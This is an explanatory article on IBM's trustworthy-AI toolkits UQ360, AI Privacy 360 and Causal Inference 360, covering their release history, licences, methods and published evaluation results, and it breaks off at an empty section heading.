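# IBM's later trustworthy-AI toolkits: Uncertainty Quantification 360, AI Privacy 360 and Causal Inference 360

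## What are the three toolkits, and how did IBM come to release them?

Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360), AI Privacy 360 and Causal Inference 360 are collections of free software for people who build machine-learning systems. IBM's research division published most of the code between 2019 and 2021, as part of a series of "360" toolkits for what the company calls trustworthy AI. UQ360 estimates how uncertain a model's predictions are, AI Privacy 360 limits the personal information a model requires or reveals, and Causal Inference 360 estimates the effects of an intervention.

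A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into a prediction. It uses a rule derived from examples, called training data, rather than one written by a programmer. An open-source toolkit is a package of code that anyone may read, use and change under its licence. All the packages here are for Python, the programming language usually used for machine learning.

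IBM's researchers explained all three toolkits with examples like a hospital using a model to predict each patient's risk of a serious illness.

Deep learning models (many-layered neural networks) often give wrong answers with high confidence, and Prasanna Sattigeri and Q. Vera Liao of IBM presented UQ360 as a response. Their medical example, quoted in insideHPC's *IBM Releases AI Toolkit for Deep Learning Uncertainties* (2021), was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors could immediately treat the patients whom the model flags with confidence and order more tests for the doubtful cases, but only if the stated confidence is reliable. UQ360 gives developers and data scientists methods for estimating a model's uncertainty as a number or range, checking the estimates against results and showing them to users. Developers can also use the estimates to improve a model, according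 to *Uncertainty Quantification 360* by Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021). High uncertainty from the data suggests improving how the data represent the world, while high uncertainty about the model may mean that it needs more data.

The hospital's model can also leak personal data. In an attack known as membership inference, an outsider can sometimes work out from a model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such attacks have persuaded researchers that some models trained on personal data should themselves count as personal information, according to IBM Research's *AI Privacy Toolkit gets a boost on dataset assessment in latest release*. The hospital must also comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires data minimisation, meaning that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs. Goldsteen, in *Reduce data privacy issues with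 machine learning models*, describes a hospital that wants to predict melanoma, a skin cancer, without storing more genetic or demographic detail than the prediction requires. AI Privacy 360 is a group of IBM tools that address both problems. IBM wrote them for model developers, with compliance departments also in mind.

A doctor deciding whether a drug would help needs an estimate of its effect, which neither a confidence figure nor a privacy guarantee provides. Causal Inference 360 estimates the effect of an intervention from records of what happened, after adjusting for the confounders in those records. A confounder is something that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the treated group may fare worse even though the drug works, so hospital records alone can mislead. IBM's announcement, *Moving ML from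 "best guess" to best data-based decisions* (2021), gives the example of people who eat eggs every morning, who may also exercise every morning. IBM intended the toolkit for data scientists, who it said had few tools for training causal models or choosing between them.

### The earlier toolkits

IBM had already released three toolkits in the series. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lets developers test and defend models against attacks, such as inputs altered to cause errors. AI Fairness 360 measures and reduces unwanted bias, and AI Explainability 360 helps explain a model's decisions. They were released in September 2018 and August 2019 respectively, according to Computerworld. The fairness toolkit set the pattern for later ones. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes a package of algorithms from the research literature that are all called in the same way, plus an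 interactive website, tutorials and guidance on choosing a method.

UQ360 descends directly from AI Fairness 360. Four of UQ360's seven authors (Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, Sattigeri, Kush Varshney and Yunfeng Zhang) had worked on the earlier toolkit. IBM's Haifa laboratory wrote causallib, the package behind Causal Inference 360, and its Dublin laboratory wrote diffprivlib, the oldest of the new privacy tools. European Union research grants later supported both diffprivlib and the newer ai-privacy-toolkit. For causal inference and privacy, the "360" label seems to have been partly a way of grouping work that IBM already had.

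### When the code appeared, and when the names did

The causallib code repository dates from 4 April 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *causallib* entry. The first packaged release, a beta version, followed on 12 July 2019, according to the release list in piwheels' *causallib*. IBM called that release "IBM Causal Inference Library" and the next one, version 0.6.0 of 13 February 2020, *Causal Inference 360*. IBM later wrote that it had released the toolkit in 2019, which is true of the code, although the toolkit didn't yet have its current name. The toolkit's website launched in late August or early September 2021, together with a new version of the package.

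diffprivlib was also public in 2019. It applies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. Holohan, Braghin and colleagues (2019), in *Diffprivlib*, submitted their description of it on 4 July of that year. The library has kept its own name throughout.

IBM released UQ360's code and name together on 8 June 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2021), at its Data & AI Digital Developer Conference.

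The name AI Privacy 360 is harder to date because it refers to a website and a group of tools rather than a single package. The ai-privacy-toolkit repository goes back to about 2021, judging by the age given in Ecosyste.ms' *ai-privacy-toolkit* entry. In the trade press, Smith's *IBM develops software to reduce personal data in AI training* calls the software the "AI Privacy and Compliance Toolkit". The toolkit's first release held only a module for anonymising training data, with data minimisation in a separate toolkit. By version 0.0.4 IBM had merged the two, and the package page, IBM's *ai-privacy-toolkit*, directed users to a community page on the AI Privacy 360 site. The site was therefore probably running in 2021 or soon after, but IBM does not appear to have given the name a dated launch.

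The name AI Privacy 360 covers several tools for assessing privacy risks and meeting privacy requirements, according to IBM's description, which the directory RAI Toolkit reproduces. The ai-privacy-toolkit page lists diffprivlib and ART as related toolkits, and it includes ART because ART contains privacy attacks and measures of leakage. IBM later added a third module to the ai-privacy-toolkit to assess the privacy risk of synthetic datasets (artificial records that imitate real ones).

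### Donation, hosting and licences

In 2020 IBM gave the three earlier toolkits to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI projects. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM, report that the foundation's technical committee voted on 18 June to host them. The formal transfer, with new websites and GitHub locations, was complete by 22 September, when the foundation announced it in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (LF AI & Data, 2020).

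IBM did not donate the later three toolkits to the foundation. diffprivlib and causallib were already public when it made the donation, but it left them out. It released UQ360 and the ai-privacy-toolkit afterwards under its own GitHub account. The only overlap is ART, which went to the foundation as a separate project and is also one of the privacy tools.

The donated projects came under what the foundation calls vendor-neutral and open governance, whereas no such outside body oversaw the later toolkits. The package page for the August 2021 release of causallib, IBM's *Causal Inference 360*, gives some idea of how IBM worked. It still contained instructions for keeping a private development copy on IBM's internal servers, which had to match the public version only when a new public release came out.

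causallib did later leave IBM's main GitHub account, though for another account and not for the foundation. In the release notes that Ecosyste.ms collects, the links lead to IBM up to version 0.9.1, of 24 November 2022, and to an account named BiomedSciAI from version 0.9.2, of 19 February 2023. The move probably happened between those dates. It changed little else that is visible from outside: Ehud Karavani, who made most of the changes to the code, went on publishing the releases, and the copyright line in the documentation still names IBM Research.

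| Package | Part of | Code public from | GitHub account | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causallib | Causal Inference 360 | 2019 | BiomedSciAI, earlier IBM | Apache 2.0 |
| diffprivlib | AI Privacy 360 | 2019 | IBM | MIT |
| ai-privacy-toolkit | AI Privacy 360 | about 2021 | IBM | MIT |
| UQ360 | UQ360 | June 2021 | IBM | In a licence file in the repository |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both permit commercial use and modification. However, IBM says that the public release of diffprivlib is for research and education only, and that anyone who wants to use it in a working product should contact the developers, according to Ecosyste.ms' *differential-privacy-library* entry. The MIT licence contains no such restriction, so IBM's statement is best read as a warning about what the software is fit for.

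### The documentation as released

UQ360 came with the fullest teaching material. An interactive website walked visitors through a model that predicts house prices, and tutorial notebooks, which mix explanation with runnable code, covered uses in healthcare and finance. IBM also classified the toolkit's 11 algorithms and gave advice on choosing among them. Further guidance, based on psychological research, covered whether to show users uncertainty as a plain number, a range or a chart. Ghosh and colleagues explain that guidance matters because the right method depends on the model, the task, the data and the user's goal, and a badly chosen method can produce poor estimates that mislead people. An accurate estimate can also mislead them if it is presented poorly.

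Version 0.6.0 of Causal Inference 360, released a year and a half before the website, already included notebooks with worked examples on health and economic data. The site added tutorials, background reading and demonstrations from healthcare, agriculture and bank marketing. IBM advised analysts to define the question and extract the data, pick a causal method, pick the machine-learning models that the method will use, and then check how well the models perform. If they perform badly, the analyst goes back and changes one of the earlier choices.

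Each privacy package had its own documentation. The diffprivlib documentation opens with a 30-second exercise on a standard dataset of iris flowers, followed by notebooks. The ai-privacy-toolkit has a manual organised by module.

### One style of command

The toolkits follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, where the command "fit" trains a model and "predict" produces predictions for new cases. Someone who knows those two commands can start using any of the toolkits without learning much new syntax.

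With UQ360, the hospital could put its existing risk model inside a wrapper, which is code that surrounds the model and adds to it. After "fit", the command "predict" returns an estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for each patient, instead of the estimate alone. The toolkit's quality measures also work with scikit-learn's routine for comparing model settings, so a developer can select the version whose ranges most often contain the true value.

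causallib wraps ordinary models too. The analyst supplies a standard method such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and calls "fit" on the patients' characteristics and the treatments they received. Further commands then estimate the average outcome if every patient had been treated and if none had, and compare the two. Because training and estimation are separate steps, the analyst can train on one group of patients and estimate the effect in another.

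The privacy packages fit the description less well. diffprivlib mostly replaces models instead of wrapping them. It supplies its own private versions of standard methods, with an extra setting, epsilon, that controls the strength of the protection. The Dublin team explained the choice in its EuroPython conference slides, IBM's *Diffprivlib* (2020), where one stated aim was to "ensure users are already familiar with diffprivlib before using it". The ai-privacy-toolkit mainly alters the data around a model, using the model to decide which details it can blur, and it works with the deep-learning libraries PyTorch and Keras as well as scikit-learn.

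Familiar commands make the methods easy to try, but also easy to run without understanding them. The same EuroPython slides included the promise "No expertise required". The causallib developers were more cautious in their package description, writing that choosing which patients to include and which characteristics to treat as confounders needs expert knowledge of the field and that no algorithm can fully automate it. Their package assumes that the user has already made those choices well. If the hospital never recorded how ill its patients were when treatment began, "fit" will still run and causallib will return an estimate of the drug's effect.

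## How do UQ360 and Causal Inference 360 produce and check their estimates?

A hospital that predicts how many days a patient will stay can later compare the prediction with the actual stay. UQ360 relies on such comparisons to produce and test its uncertainty ranges. Analysts can check Causal Inference 360's estimates only indirectly, because nobody sees how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

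### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A prediction has aleatoric uncertainty when the data are noisy. Two patients with identical records may stay in the hospital for four days and nine days, and no model given only those records can tell them apart. The hospital could reduce this uncertainty only by recording something new about its patients. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has too little information to learn from. If the training data include hardly anyone over 90, the prediction for a 95-year-old is largely guesswork. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022) describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle, for example with more training data or a better model.

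Only some of UQ360's algorithms separate epistemic uncertainty from the total. According to UQ360's documentation page *Intrinsic UQ Algorithms*, Gaussian process regression and Bayesian neural network regression can return a range for the epistemic part as well as the total. The page's section on quantile regression repeats the sentence about an epistemic range, but the command there has no option for one and returns only the total.

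*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that how a developer measures and splits uncertainty determines which cases a model leaves undecided and which it flags as unlike its training data.

### Predicting the errors of a finished model

Ghosh and colleagues divide UQ360's algorithms into intrinsic and extrinsic methods. An intrinsic method builds the uncertainty estimate into the model, so the hospital would have to train a new model to use it. An extrinsic method adds an estimate to a model the hospital already has.

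The extrinsic method that IBM puts first in its examples is the meta-model, a second model that predicts the first one's errors. The code in IBM's *UQ360*, the package's introductory page, goes through these steps (with length of stay as the thing to predict):

1. The developer splits the patient records into three parts, for training, calibration and testing.
2. The developer trains the base model on the first part to predict length of stay.
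3. The base model predicts the stays in the calibration part, and the meta-model learns from those patients' characteristics how large the errors tend to be.
4. For each new patient, the package returns the base model's estimate with a lower and an upper bound around it.

The third step needs fresh records because a model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new cases. The shorter listing in Ghosh and colleagues' paper passes all the training data in one command and doesn't show the split.

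Ghosh and colleagues credit the regression version of the method to *Uncertainty Prediction for Deep Sequential Regression Using Meta Models* (Navrátil, Arnold and Elder, 2020), which also explains how to turn a predicted error into an interval with a chosen level of confidence. The developer divides each actual error on held-out cases by the predicted error, then finds the multiplier, k, that would have covered the desired share of those cases, such as 95%. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus k times the predicted error. If the predicted stay is 6 days, the predicted error is 1.5 days and k is 2, the interval runs from 3 to 9 days. The calculation assumes that errors on new patients will behave like those on the held-out ones.

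The results depended heavily on how much access the meta-model had to the base model's internal workings. Navrátil, Arnold and Elder tested three versions on hourly road traffic and on simulated output from an oil reservoir. They penalised intervals for extending further than necessary and for failing to reach the true value, and compared the scores with that of a constant band, which has the same width for every case. On the traffic data, a black-box meta-model, which had no access to the internals, improved on the constant band by only 1.2%. A meta-model with access improved on it by 55.3%, and one trained jointly with the base model by 59.3%. On the reservoir data, the gains were 30.3%, 44.9% and 46.6% respectively. When the reservoir conditions differed from those in training, the black-box version's gain fell to 12.8%, while the joint version still gained 50.5%.

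These tests used recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, so the figures may not apply to tables of patient records. Still, UQ360's *Algorithms* lists the meta-model only in its black-box form. A hospital that uses it should at least check that its intervals perform better than a band of constant width.

The other extrinsic methods include several ways to recalibrate confidence scores, and the infinitesimal jackknife, which estimates without retraining how a model would have changed if its training data had been slightly different. Of the intrinsic methods, quantile regression trains separate models for the top and bottom of the range, and Bayesian neural networks use a spread of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number.

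### Coverage and width

UQ360's *Regression Metrics* gives the toolkit's two basic measures for intervals. Prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), or coverage, is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Mean prediction interval width (MPIW) is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds.

Suppose the hospital asks for 95% intervals, and 88 of 100 patients' actual stays fall inside their predicted intervals. Coverage is 0.88, so the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because intervals that held 95% of stays would capture 88 or fewer out of 100 in less than one test in a hundred.

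Widening every interval would raise the coverage. A range of 0 to 365 days would contain nearly every stay but would be useless for planning beds.

The package's own example of choosing a model does not account for this trade-off. It uses scikit-learn's search routine to compare eight versions of quantile regression, with between 1 and 50 decision trees, and scores higher coverage as better without limit. A developer who wanted 95% coverage would therefore get a version with 99% rather than one with exactly 95%, however wide its intervals were. The version with one tree gives nearly the same interval for every case, because the example shrinks each tree's correction to a hundredth of its size, but this does not count against it in the coverage score.

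UQ360's summary command reports both coverage and width by default, along with a third measure from *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves* (Navrátil, Elder and colleagues, 2021). The method scales all of a model's intervals by a common factor and plots the share of missed values against the average width at each setting. A good model needs less width for the same share of misses. This third measure is the model's improvement over a band of constant width, averaged across all the settings.

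In one artificial test, the intervals of two models were scaled so that each missed 5% of the true values. The Gaussian process intervals had an average width of 1.4, against 2.2 for a constant band around the same predictions. Quantile regression, the method in the package's selection example, had an average width of 2.6, against 1.7 for a constant band. Judged by coverage alone, the two models would have been equal. Comparing models at a single miss rate can also mislead. In another example, a model did worse than the constant band when both missed 70% of values and better when both missed 20%.

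An overall figure can also hide poor results for some patients. Coverage of 95% might combine 99% for younger patients with 80% for the oldest. UQ360 can show such differences by plotting coverage against a characteristic such as age. Yes-or-no predictions, such as those for sepsis, have no interval to measure, so the toolkit offers other metrics. One is expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

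### Showing uncertainty to users

In IBM's guidance on communicating uncertainty, the display depends on the type of prediction. For a yes-or-no prediction, UQ360 produces a confidence score. For a quantity such as length of stay, Ghosh and colleagues list numerical ranges, charts with intervals, density plots (curves that are highest over the most likely values) and quantile dot plots.

A quantile dot plot replaces the curve with a fixed number of equally likely dots, 20 by default in UQ360. If three of the 20 dots lie beyond ten days, the patient has about a 3 in 20 chance of staying longer than that. According to Scientific American, people may find such counts easier to use than percentages, possibly because they encounter counts in everyday life. The evidence Ghosh and colleagues cite for dot plots is a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues of decisions about public transport. Doctors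 reading a risk estimate face a different task, so a hospital would benefit from testing the display on its own staff.

### The 2022 survey

Pintz and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, compared UQ360 with other toolkits in 2022. They examined 180 GitHub repositories and found 11 that qualified as uncertainty toolkits for deep learning. UQ360 had the widest range of methods and was the only one that covered intrinsic methods, methods for finished models and recalibration. They also singled out its guidance on choosing a method and communicating the results as a step in the right direction.

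UQ360's weakness was its lack of flexibility. Most of its methods accepted only tabular data, and many fixed the training procedure or even the network design, so developers who wanted something different often had to rewrite the package's code. Pyro and TensorFlow Probability, the two other toolkits the survey examined closely, offered fewer kinds of method but supplied parts that developers could fit into their own networks. The survey also found that UQ360's code was readable but could check its inputs more often.

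UQ360 led in 2022 but may not lead now. The theory guide for Lightning UQ Box, a toolkit that was not among the 11, covers families of methods missing from UQ360's list, such as those based on diffusion models.

### Making treated and untreated patients comparable

As an example for Causal Inference 360, suppose the hospital has records of 200 patients, 100 with a severe illness and 100 with a mild one. Doctors gave a drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones.

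| Group | Patients | Recovered | Weight | Patients after weighting | Recovered after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 80 | 40 (50%) | 1.25 | 100 | 50 |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 8 (40%) | 5 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild, treated | 20 | 18 (90%) | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| Mild, untreated | 80 | 64 (80%) | 1.25 | 100 | 80 |

Among both severe and mild cases, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones. A raw comparison makes the drug look harmful, with 58% of treated patients recovering against 72% of untreated ones, because severity is a confounder and most of the treated patients were severe cases.

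Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the probability that someone like them would receive the treatment they did. A severe case had an 80% chance of getting the drug, so each treated severe case counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients. A mild case had a 20% chance, so each treated mild case counts as five. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each contain 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and the recovery rate is 70% with the drug and 60% without it.

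The analyst can read each patient's probability of treatment, known as the propensity, from a table when there is only one confounder, but the model that causallib wraps has to estimate it when there are hundreds.

Standardisation models the outcome instead. The analyst trains a model that uses severity and treatment to predict recovery, predicts every patient's recovery with and without the drug, and compares the two averages. In this example, the averages are again 70% and 60%. Doubly robust estimation combines a propensity model with an outcome model, and its standard forms still give a sound estimate if only one of the models is correct.

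### The checks at work on arthritis patients

Shimoni, Ehud Karavani (causallib's main developer) and colleagues at IBM demonstrated how to check such models in *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition in Causal Inference* (2019). They used US insurance claims from 121,915 people with rheumatoid arthritis to ask whether TNF blockers, a family of anti-inflammatory drugs, changed patients' risk of anaemia within a year compared with other drugs for the disease. They adjusted for 263 characteristics from the six months before diagnosis.

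They began with logistic regression as the propensity model and checked whether weighting had made the two groups alike. For each characteristic, they measured the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Several differences still exceeded the customary limit of 0.1. They also checked whether the model was calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the patients it assigned a 30% chance of treatment had been treated. It was poorly calibrated over most of its range. They replaced it with a version that adjusts its probabilities to match the observed frequencies, which improved both the balance between the groups and the calibration.

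Another check exposed a problem in the data. When the team plotted the propensities, many treated patients had a value of 1, meaning their predicted probability of treatment was 100%. Weighting cannot work for these patients because the other group contains almost nobody like them. This violates positivity, the requirement in causal methods that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. The team traced the problem to people who had taken arthritis drugs before their recorded diagnosis. These patients almost never switched to a different treatment afterwards.

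They therefore removed everyone who had taken such a drug in the previous year, which left 92,496 patients. This also changed the question, because the estimate now applied only to people new to these drugs. Afterwards, every characteristic was within the 0.1 limit and the calibration was better. Shimoni and colleagues advise dealing with positivity before balance or calibration, because a positivity violation can spoil both.

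They also measured how well the propensity model could tell treated patients from untreated ones, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Near-perfect separation, normally the goal, is a warning here because it suggests that some patients could only ever have received one treatment. In the team's experience, values between 0.7 and 0.8 gave the most reliable results. After weighting, AUC should fall to about 0.5, as it would in a randomised trial. Theirs was 0.47, with a margin of error that included 0.5.

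The outcome model had a different fault. The team used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict each patient's risk of anaemia with and without TNF blockers, and plotted one prediction against the other. On the training data, treated and untreated patients fell in separate areas of the plot, although they should have overlapped. The team attributed this to the forest having, in effect, memorised the patients. The forest left out the trees trained on a patient when predicting that patient's actual outcome, but not when predicting the outcome under the treatment the patient did not receive. The team concluded that scikit-learn's random forest was unsuitable, without substantial changes, for estimating effects on its own training data. On held-out patients the fault disappeared, but the predicted effects were very small.

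Finally, they tested the propensity model on smaller groups. Balance remained good for the 25,480 patients over 65, with only one characteristic slightly above the limit. Several characteristics exceeded the limit for the 4,111 patients over 75 with cardiovascular disease, though the team thought this balance was still acceptable for many purposes. The estimated reduction in anaemia risk with TNF blockers was 0.84% overall, 1.1% in the over-65s and 1.5% in the smallest group. They gave these figures only as an illustration and drew no clinical conclusions. They also warned that repeatedly adjusting a model after looking at its results on held-out patients makes those results too optimistic.

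### The confounder that nobody recorded

Shimoni and colleagues say that a model that fails on what the hospital observed cannot be trusted on what the hospital did not observe, but that a model that passes may still be wrong. For example, the positivity plot reduces all of a patient's characteristics to a single probability, so it can miss a small group that always receives the same treatment. Most seriously, no check can confirm that the analyst has measured every confounder.

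Suppose the hospital in the earlier example never recorded severity, and its 200 patients look identical on everything it did record. The propensity model gives each patient a 50% chance of treatment, and exactly half received the drug, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The groups are balanced on every recorded characteristic, no propensity is near 0 or 1, and the AUC is 0.5. Every patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is still 58% recovery with the drug against 72% without it. The propensity model passes every check, but the estimate would lead the hospital to reject a drug that works.

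Shimoni and colleagues note that their plot of predicted outcomes sometimes suggests a missing confounder, when treated and untreated patients fall in different areas. It would not do so in this example, because the predictions for all 200 patients are the same. Agreement between repeated runs would not reveal a missing confounder either. In the arthritis study, the estimates varied by less than 0.1% when the team trained the models on different parts of the data, but any confounder missing from the insurance claims was missing from every part.

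## How does AI Privacy 360 protect personal data, and how strong is the protection?

A hospital estimating a drug's effect has good reason to record anything about its patients that might be a confounder, but the GDPR's data minimisation principle limits what it may collect. AI Privacy 360 addresses this conflict with three main methods. Model-guided anonymisation and differential privacy protect the people in a model's training data. The third, data minimisation, reduces what the hospital has to ask each new patient once the model is in use.

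### Grouping patients who look alike

The ai-privacy-toolkit's anonymisation method uses k-anonymity, which means that each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k-1 others. Quasi-identifiers are attributes such as age, postcode and occupation, which do not name anyone but can identify a person in combination. If k is 100, an attacker who knows all of a patient's quasi-identifiers can narrow the search only to a group of at least 100 records, and has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right one.

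Standard methods replace exact values with ranges, so that patients aged 31, 32 and 34 all become "31-34". Models trained on such data have often been inaccurate, because the grouping ignores which details the model needs. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, use the model itself to choose the groups:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on the original records and collects its prediction for each one.
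2. A decision tree learns to reproduce those predictions. Each leaf (the end of a branch) must hold at least k records.
3. In each leaf, the toolkit picks a real record near the middle of the group, and every record in the leaf takes that record's quasi-identifier values.
4. The developer retrains the model on the altered records.

The tree separates patients whose model predictions differ, so merging the patients within a leaf mostly removes detail the model was not using. The retrained model also accepts new patients' data in the usual form, because the representative values are real values rather than ranges.

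IBM's main argument for anonymisation is that it doesn't require changing the training algorithm. IBM Research points out that differential privacy usually requires a different algorithm for each type of model, which is awkward for an organisation that uses many types and impossible if an outside company does the training. Anonymisation happens before training, so one procedure works for every type of model.

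k-anonymity has two well-known weaknesses, and Goldsteen and colleagues acknowledge both. It depends on a complete list of quasi-identifiers, since an attribute left off the list may be enough to pick a patient out of the group. It also fails to protect a secret that the whole group shares. If all 100 patients in a group have melanoma, an attacker learns the diagnosis without finding the right record. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, likewise note that the 1-in-k limit covers re-identification but not this kind of disclosure.

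Model-guided grouping may make the shared-secret problem worse if someone sees the anonymised records, because the tree groups patients who have the same predicted diagnosis. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires a variety of sensitive values in each group. Goldsteen and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to l-diversity, but they implemented only k-anonymity.

### Adding noise

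Diffprivlib offers differential privacy, a protection that holds whatever else an attacker knows. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of its patients with melanoma. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by epsilon. If epsilon is 0.5, the scale is 2. The published count is then off by 2 on average, and it falls within 6 of the true figure about 95% of the time.

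Formally, a procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results O,

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O].

With an epsilon of 0.5, any result is at most 1.65 times as likely with a particular patient in the data as without. The factor is 2.7 for an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 for an epsilon of 10, which is hardly a limit. Private neural networks usually satisfy a looser version of this guarantee, which adds a small allowance called delta to the maximum probability.

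diffprivlib's models use an epsilon of 1.0 unless the developer changes it, according to PyPI's *Diffprivlib v0.6*. The library also contains the noise mechanisms themselves, which it recommends only to experts, and tools for tasks such as private histograms. Another component, the budget accountant, tracks the total privacy loss, because every release reveals a little more. Two counts with an epsilon of 0.5 each, for example, have a combined epsilon of 1.

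The developer should also specify each attribute's possible range, because the amount of noise depends on how far one patient could shift the result. Without these ranges, diffprivlib's example model gives a warning but trains anyway. Someone who ignores the warning could get weaker protection than expected from the chosen epsilon, because the smallest and largest values in the data can reveal something about a patient.

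Even a correct guarantee covers only the procedure's output. The hospital still holds every patient's exact record, and a thief who copied the database would get them all. Staab and colleagues also write in their survey that a differentially private model needs more training data than an ordinary one to reach the same accuracy, which conflicts with the aim of collecting less data.

### Attacks on the protected models

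Goldsteen and colleagues tested both kinds of protection with a strong membership inference attack, in which the attacker already had part of the training data. Half the people the attacker had to classify were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models trained on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, predict income. Those trained on the Loan dataset, which comes from the lender Lending Club, predict the status of a loan.

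In each cell below, the first number is the model's accuracy on new cases and the second is the attack's accuracy.

| Data and model | Unprotected | Anonymised | Differentially private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, random forest | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.51 (k = 100) | 0.80 / 0.50 (epsilon = 1) |
| Loan, neural network | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.50 (k = 200) | 0.87 / 0.50 (epsilon = 3.1) |
| Adult, random forest | 0.83 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.51 (k = 50) | 0.79 / 0.50 (epsilon = 1) |
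| Adult, neural network | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.50 (k = 50) | 0.83 / 0.50 (epsilon = 2.11) |

The random forest on the Loan data gave the best result. Anonymisation cut the attack's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.51 without reducing the model's accuracy. This may be partly because the team treated only 18 of the 43 attributes as quasi-identifiers and left the others unchanged. On the Adult data they anonymised every attribute, and the neural network's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.81, a large loss given that the attack was only 53% accurate before anonymisation.

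Anonymisation matched or beat differential privacy in most of these tests. However, the team used two packages other than diffprivlib for the differentially private models, so the results do not measure diffprivlib's performance.

The anonymisation method produced more accurate models than three older, general-purpose k-anonymity methods in every test. It had only a slight advantage, mainly for neural networks, over an earlier method that groups records by their true labels.

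The approach failed on Purchase100, a dataset of shoppers' purchases with many attributes and few similar records. An unprotected model was right 66% of the time, and one trained with differential privacy reached 42%. The anonymised model reached at most 24%, even with k set to 2, the lowest possible value. When almost every record is unique, merging even two of them destroys a lot of information. A hospital with detailed genetic data would probably have the same problem.

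An attack with accuracy close to 0.5 performs about as well as guessing overall, but it may still succeed against some people. If an attack identifies 50 people out of 10,000 with certainty and guesses about the rest, its expected accuracy is only 50.25%. Similarly, in one of the team's own results, an attack on a differentially private random forest on the Loan data, with epsilon set to 10, had an overall accuracy of 0.50. It identified fewer than 1% of the people in the training data, but it was right 66% of the time when it named someone as a member.

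Staab and colleagues point out in their survey that data protection law protects individuals, while researchers usually score attacks over a whole population. They also note that attempts to reconstruct hidden attributes give only a lower limit on the risk, because a better attacker might reconstruct more. The same is true of membership inference.

### Asking new patients for less

Organizations can be fined for collecting too much detail. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) cites a €2.75 million fine against the Dutch tax authority in a case about fraud detection for childcare benefits. The authority had given its fraud model each applicant's citizenship, although knowing whether the person was a resident would have worked as well.

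The toolkit's minimisation method looks for ways to collect less data, or less detailed data. In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) again train a decision tree to reproduce the model's predictions. The values at which the tree splits an attribute become the boundaries of ranges. If the tree splits age only at 40 and 65, the hospital needs to know only which of three age ranges a patient is in. If the tree never uses an attribute, the hospital can stop asking for it.

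The toolkit then runs the original model on the coarser data and counts how many of its predictions stay the same. If more stay the same than the developer requires, the toolkit prunes the tree one level at a time, which widens the ranges. If too few do, it restores attributes to full detail one by one, starting with the one whose coarsening hides the least information relative to the accuracy lost. The model never changes, and the method does not need the original training data, so a hospital could apply it to a system already in use.

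One test used answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and a neural network that predicts how happy people are in their marriages. When the team required every prediction to stay the same, the method dropped marital status and reduced general happiness to two categories, but left everything else in full detail. When they let 2% of predictions change, the method also grouped race into two categories, work status into five and age into 54 ranges.

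They then measured disclosure risk. Each record scores 1 divided by the number of records with its combination of values, and the disclosure risk is the average of these scores, so a risk of 1 means that every record is unique. The original data scored 0.788. The version with no accuracy loss was barely lower, at 0.771, while the version with a 2% loss scored 0.047, which corresponds to an average of about 21 records for each combination.

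A hospital might not reduce the risk this much by printing the ranges on a form. The test covered 2,446 people, and a score of 0.047 means they had at most about 115 different combinations of answers. Fifty-four age ranges and an exact number of children would normally produce more than that on their own. Goldsteen and colleagues therefore probably measured the risk after software had replaced each record with its group's representative, which is another way to use the method. This hides more than the form would, but patients must first give the software exact answers that the form would never collect.

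The method's own measure of privacy, the normalised certainty penalty (NCP), differed little between the two versions. NCP is the average width of the ranges, each taken as a share of its attribute's full span, so a ten-year range on a scale of 100 years scores 0.1. A score of 0 means that no information is lost and 1 that all of it is. The version with no accuracy loss scored 0.175 and the version with a 2% loss scored 0.190, although disclosure risk was about 16 times lower in the second. Part of this mismatch may arise because the team calculated NCP for the fixed ranges.

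### What the information-loss score misses

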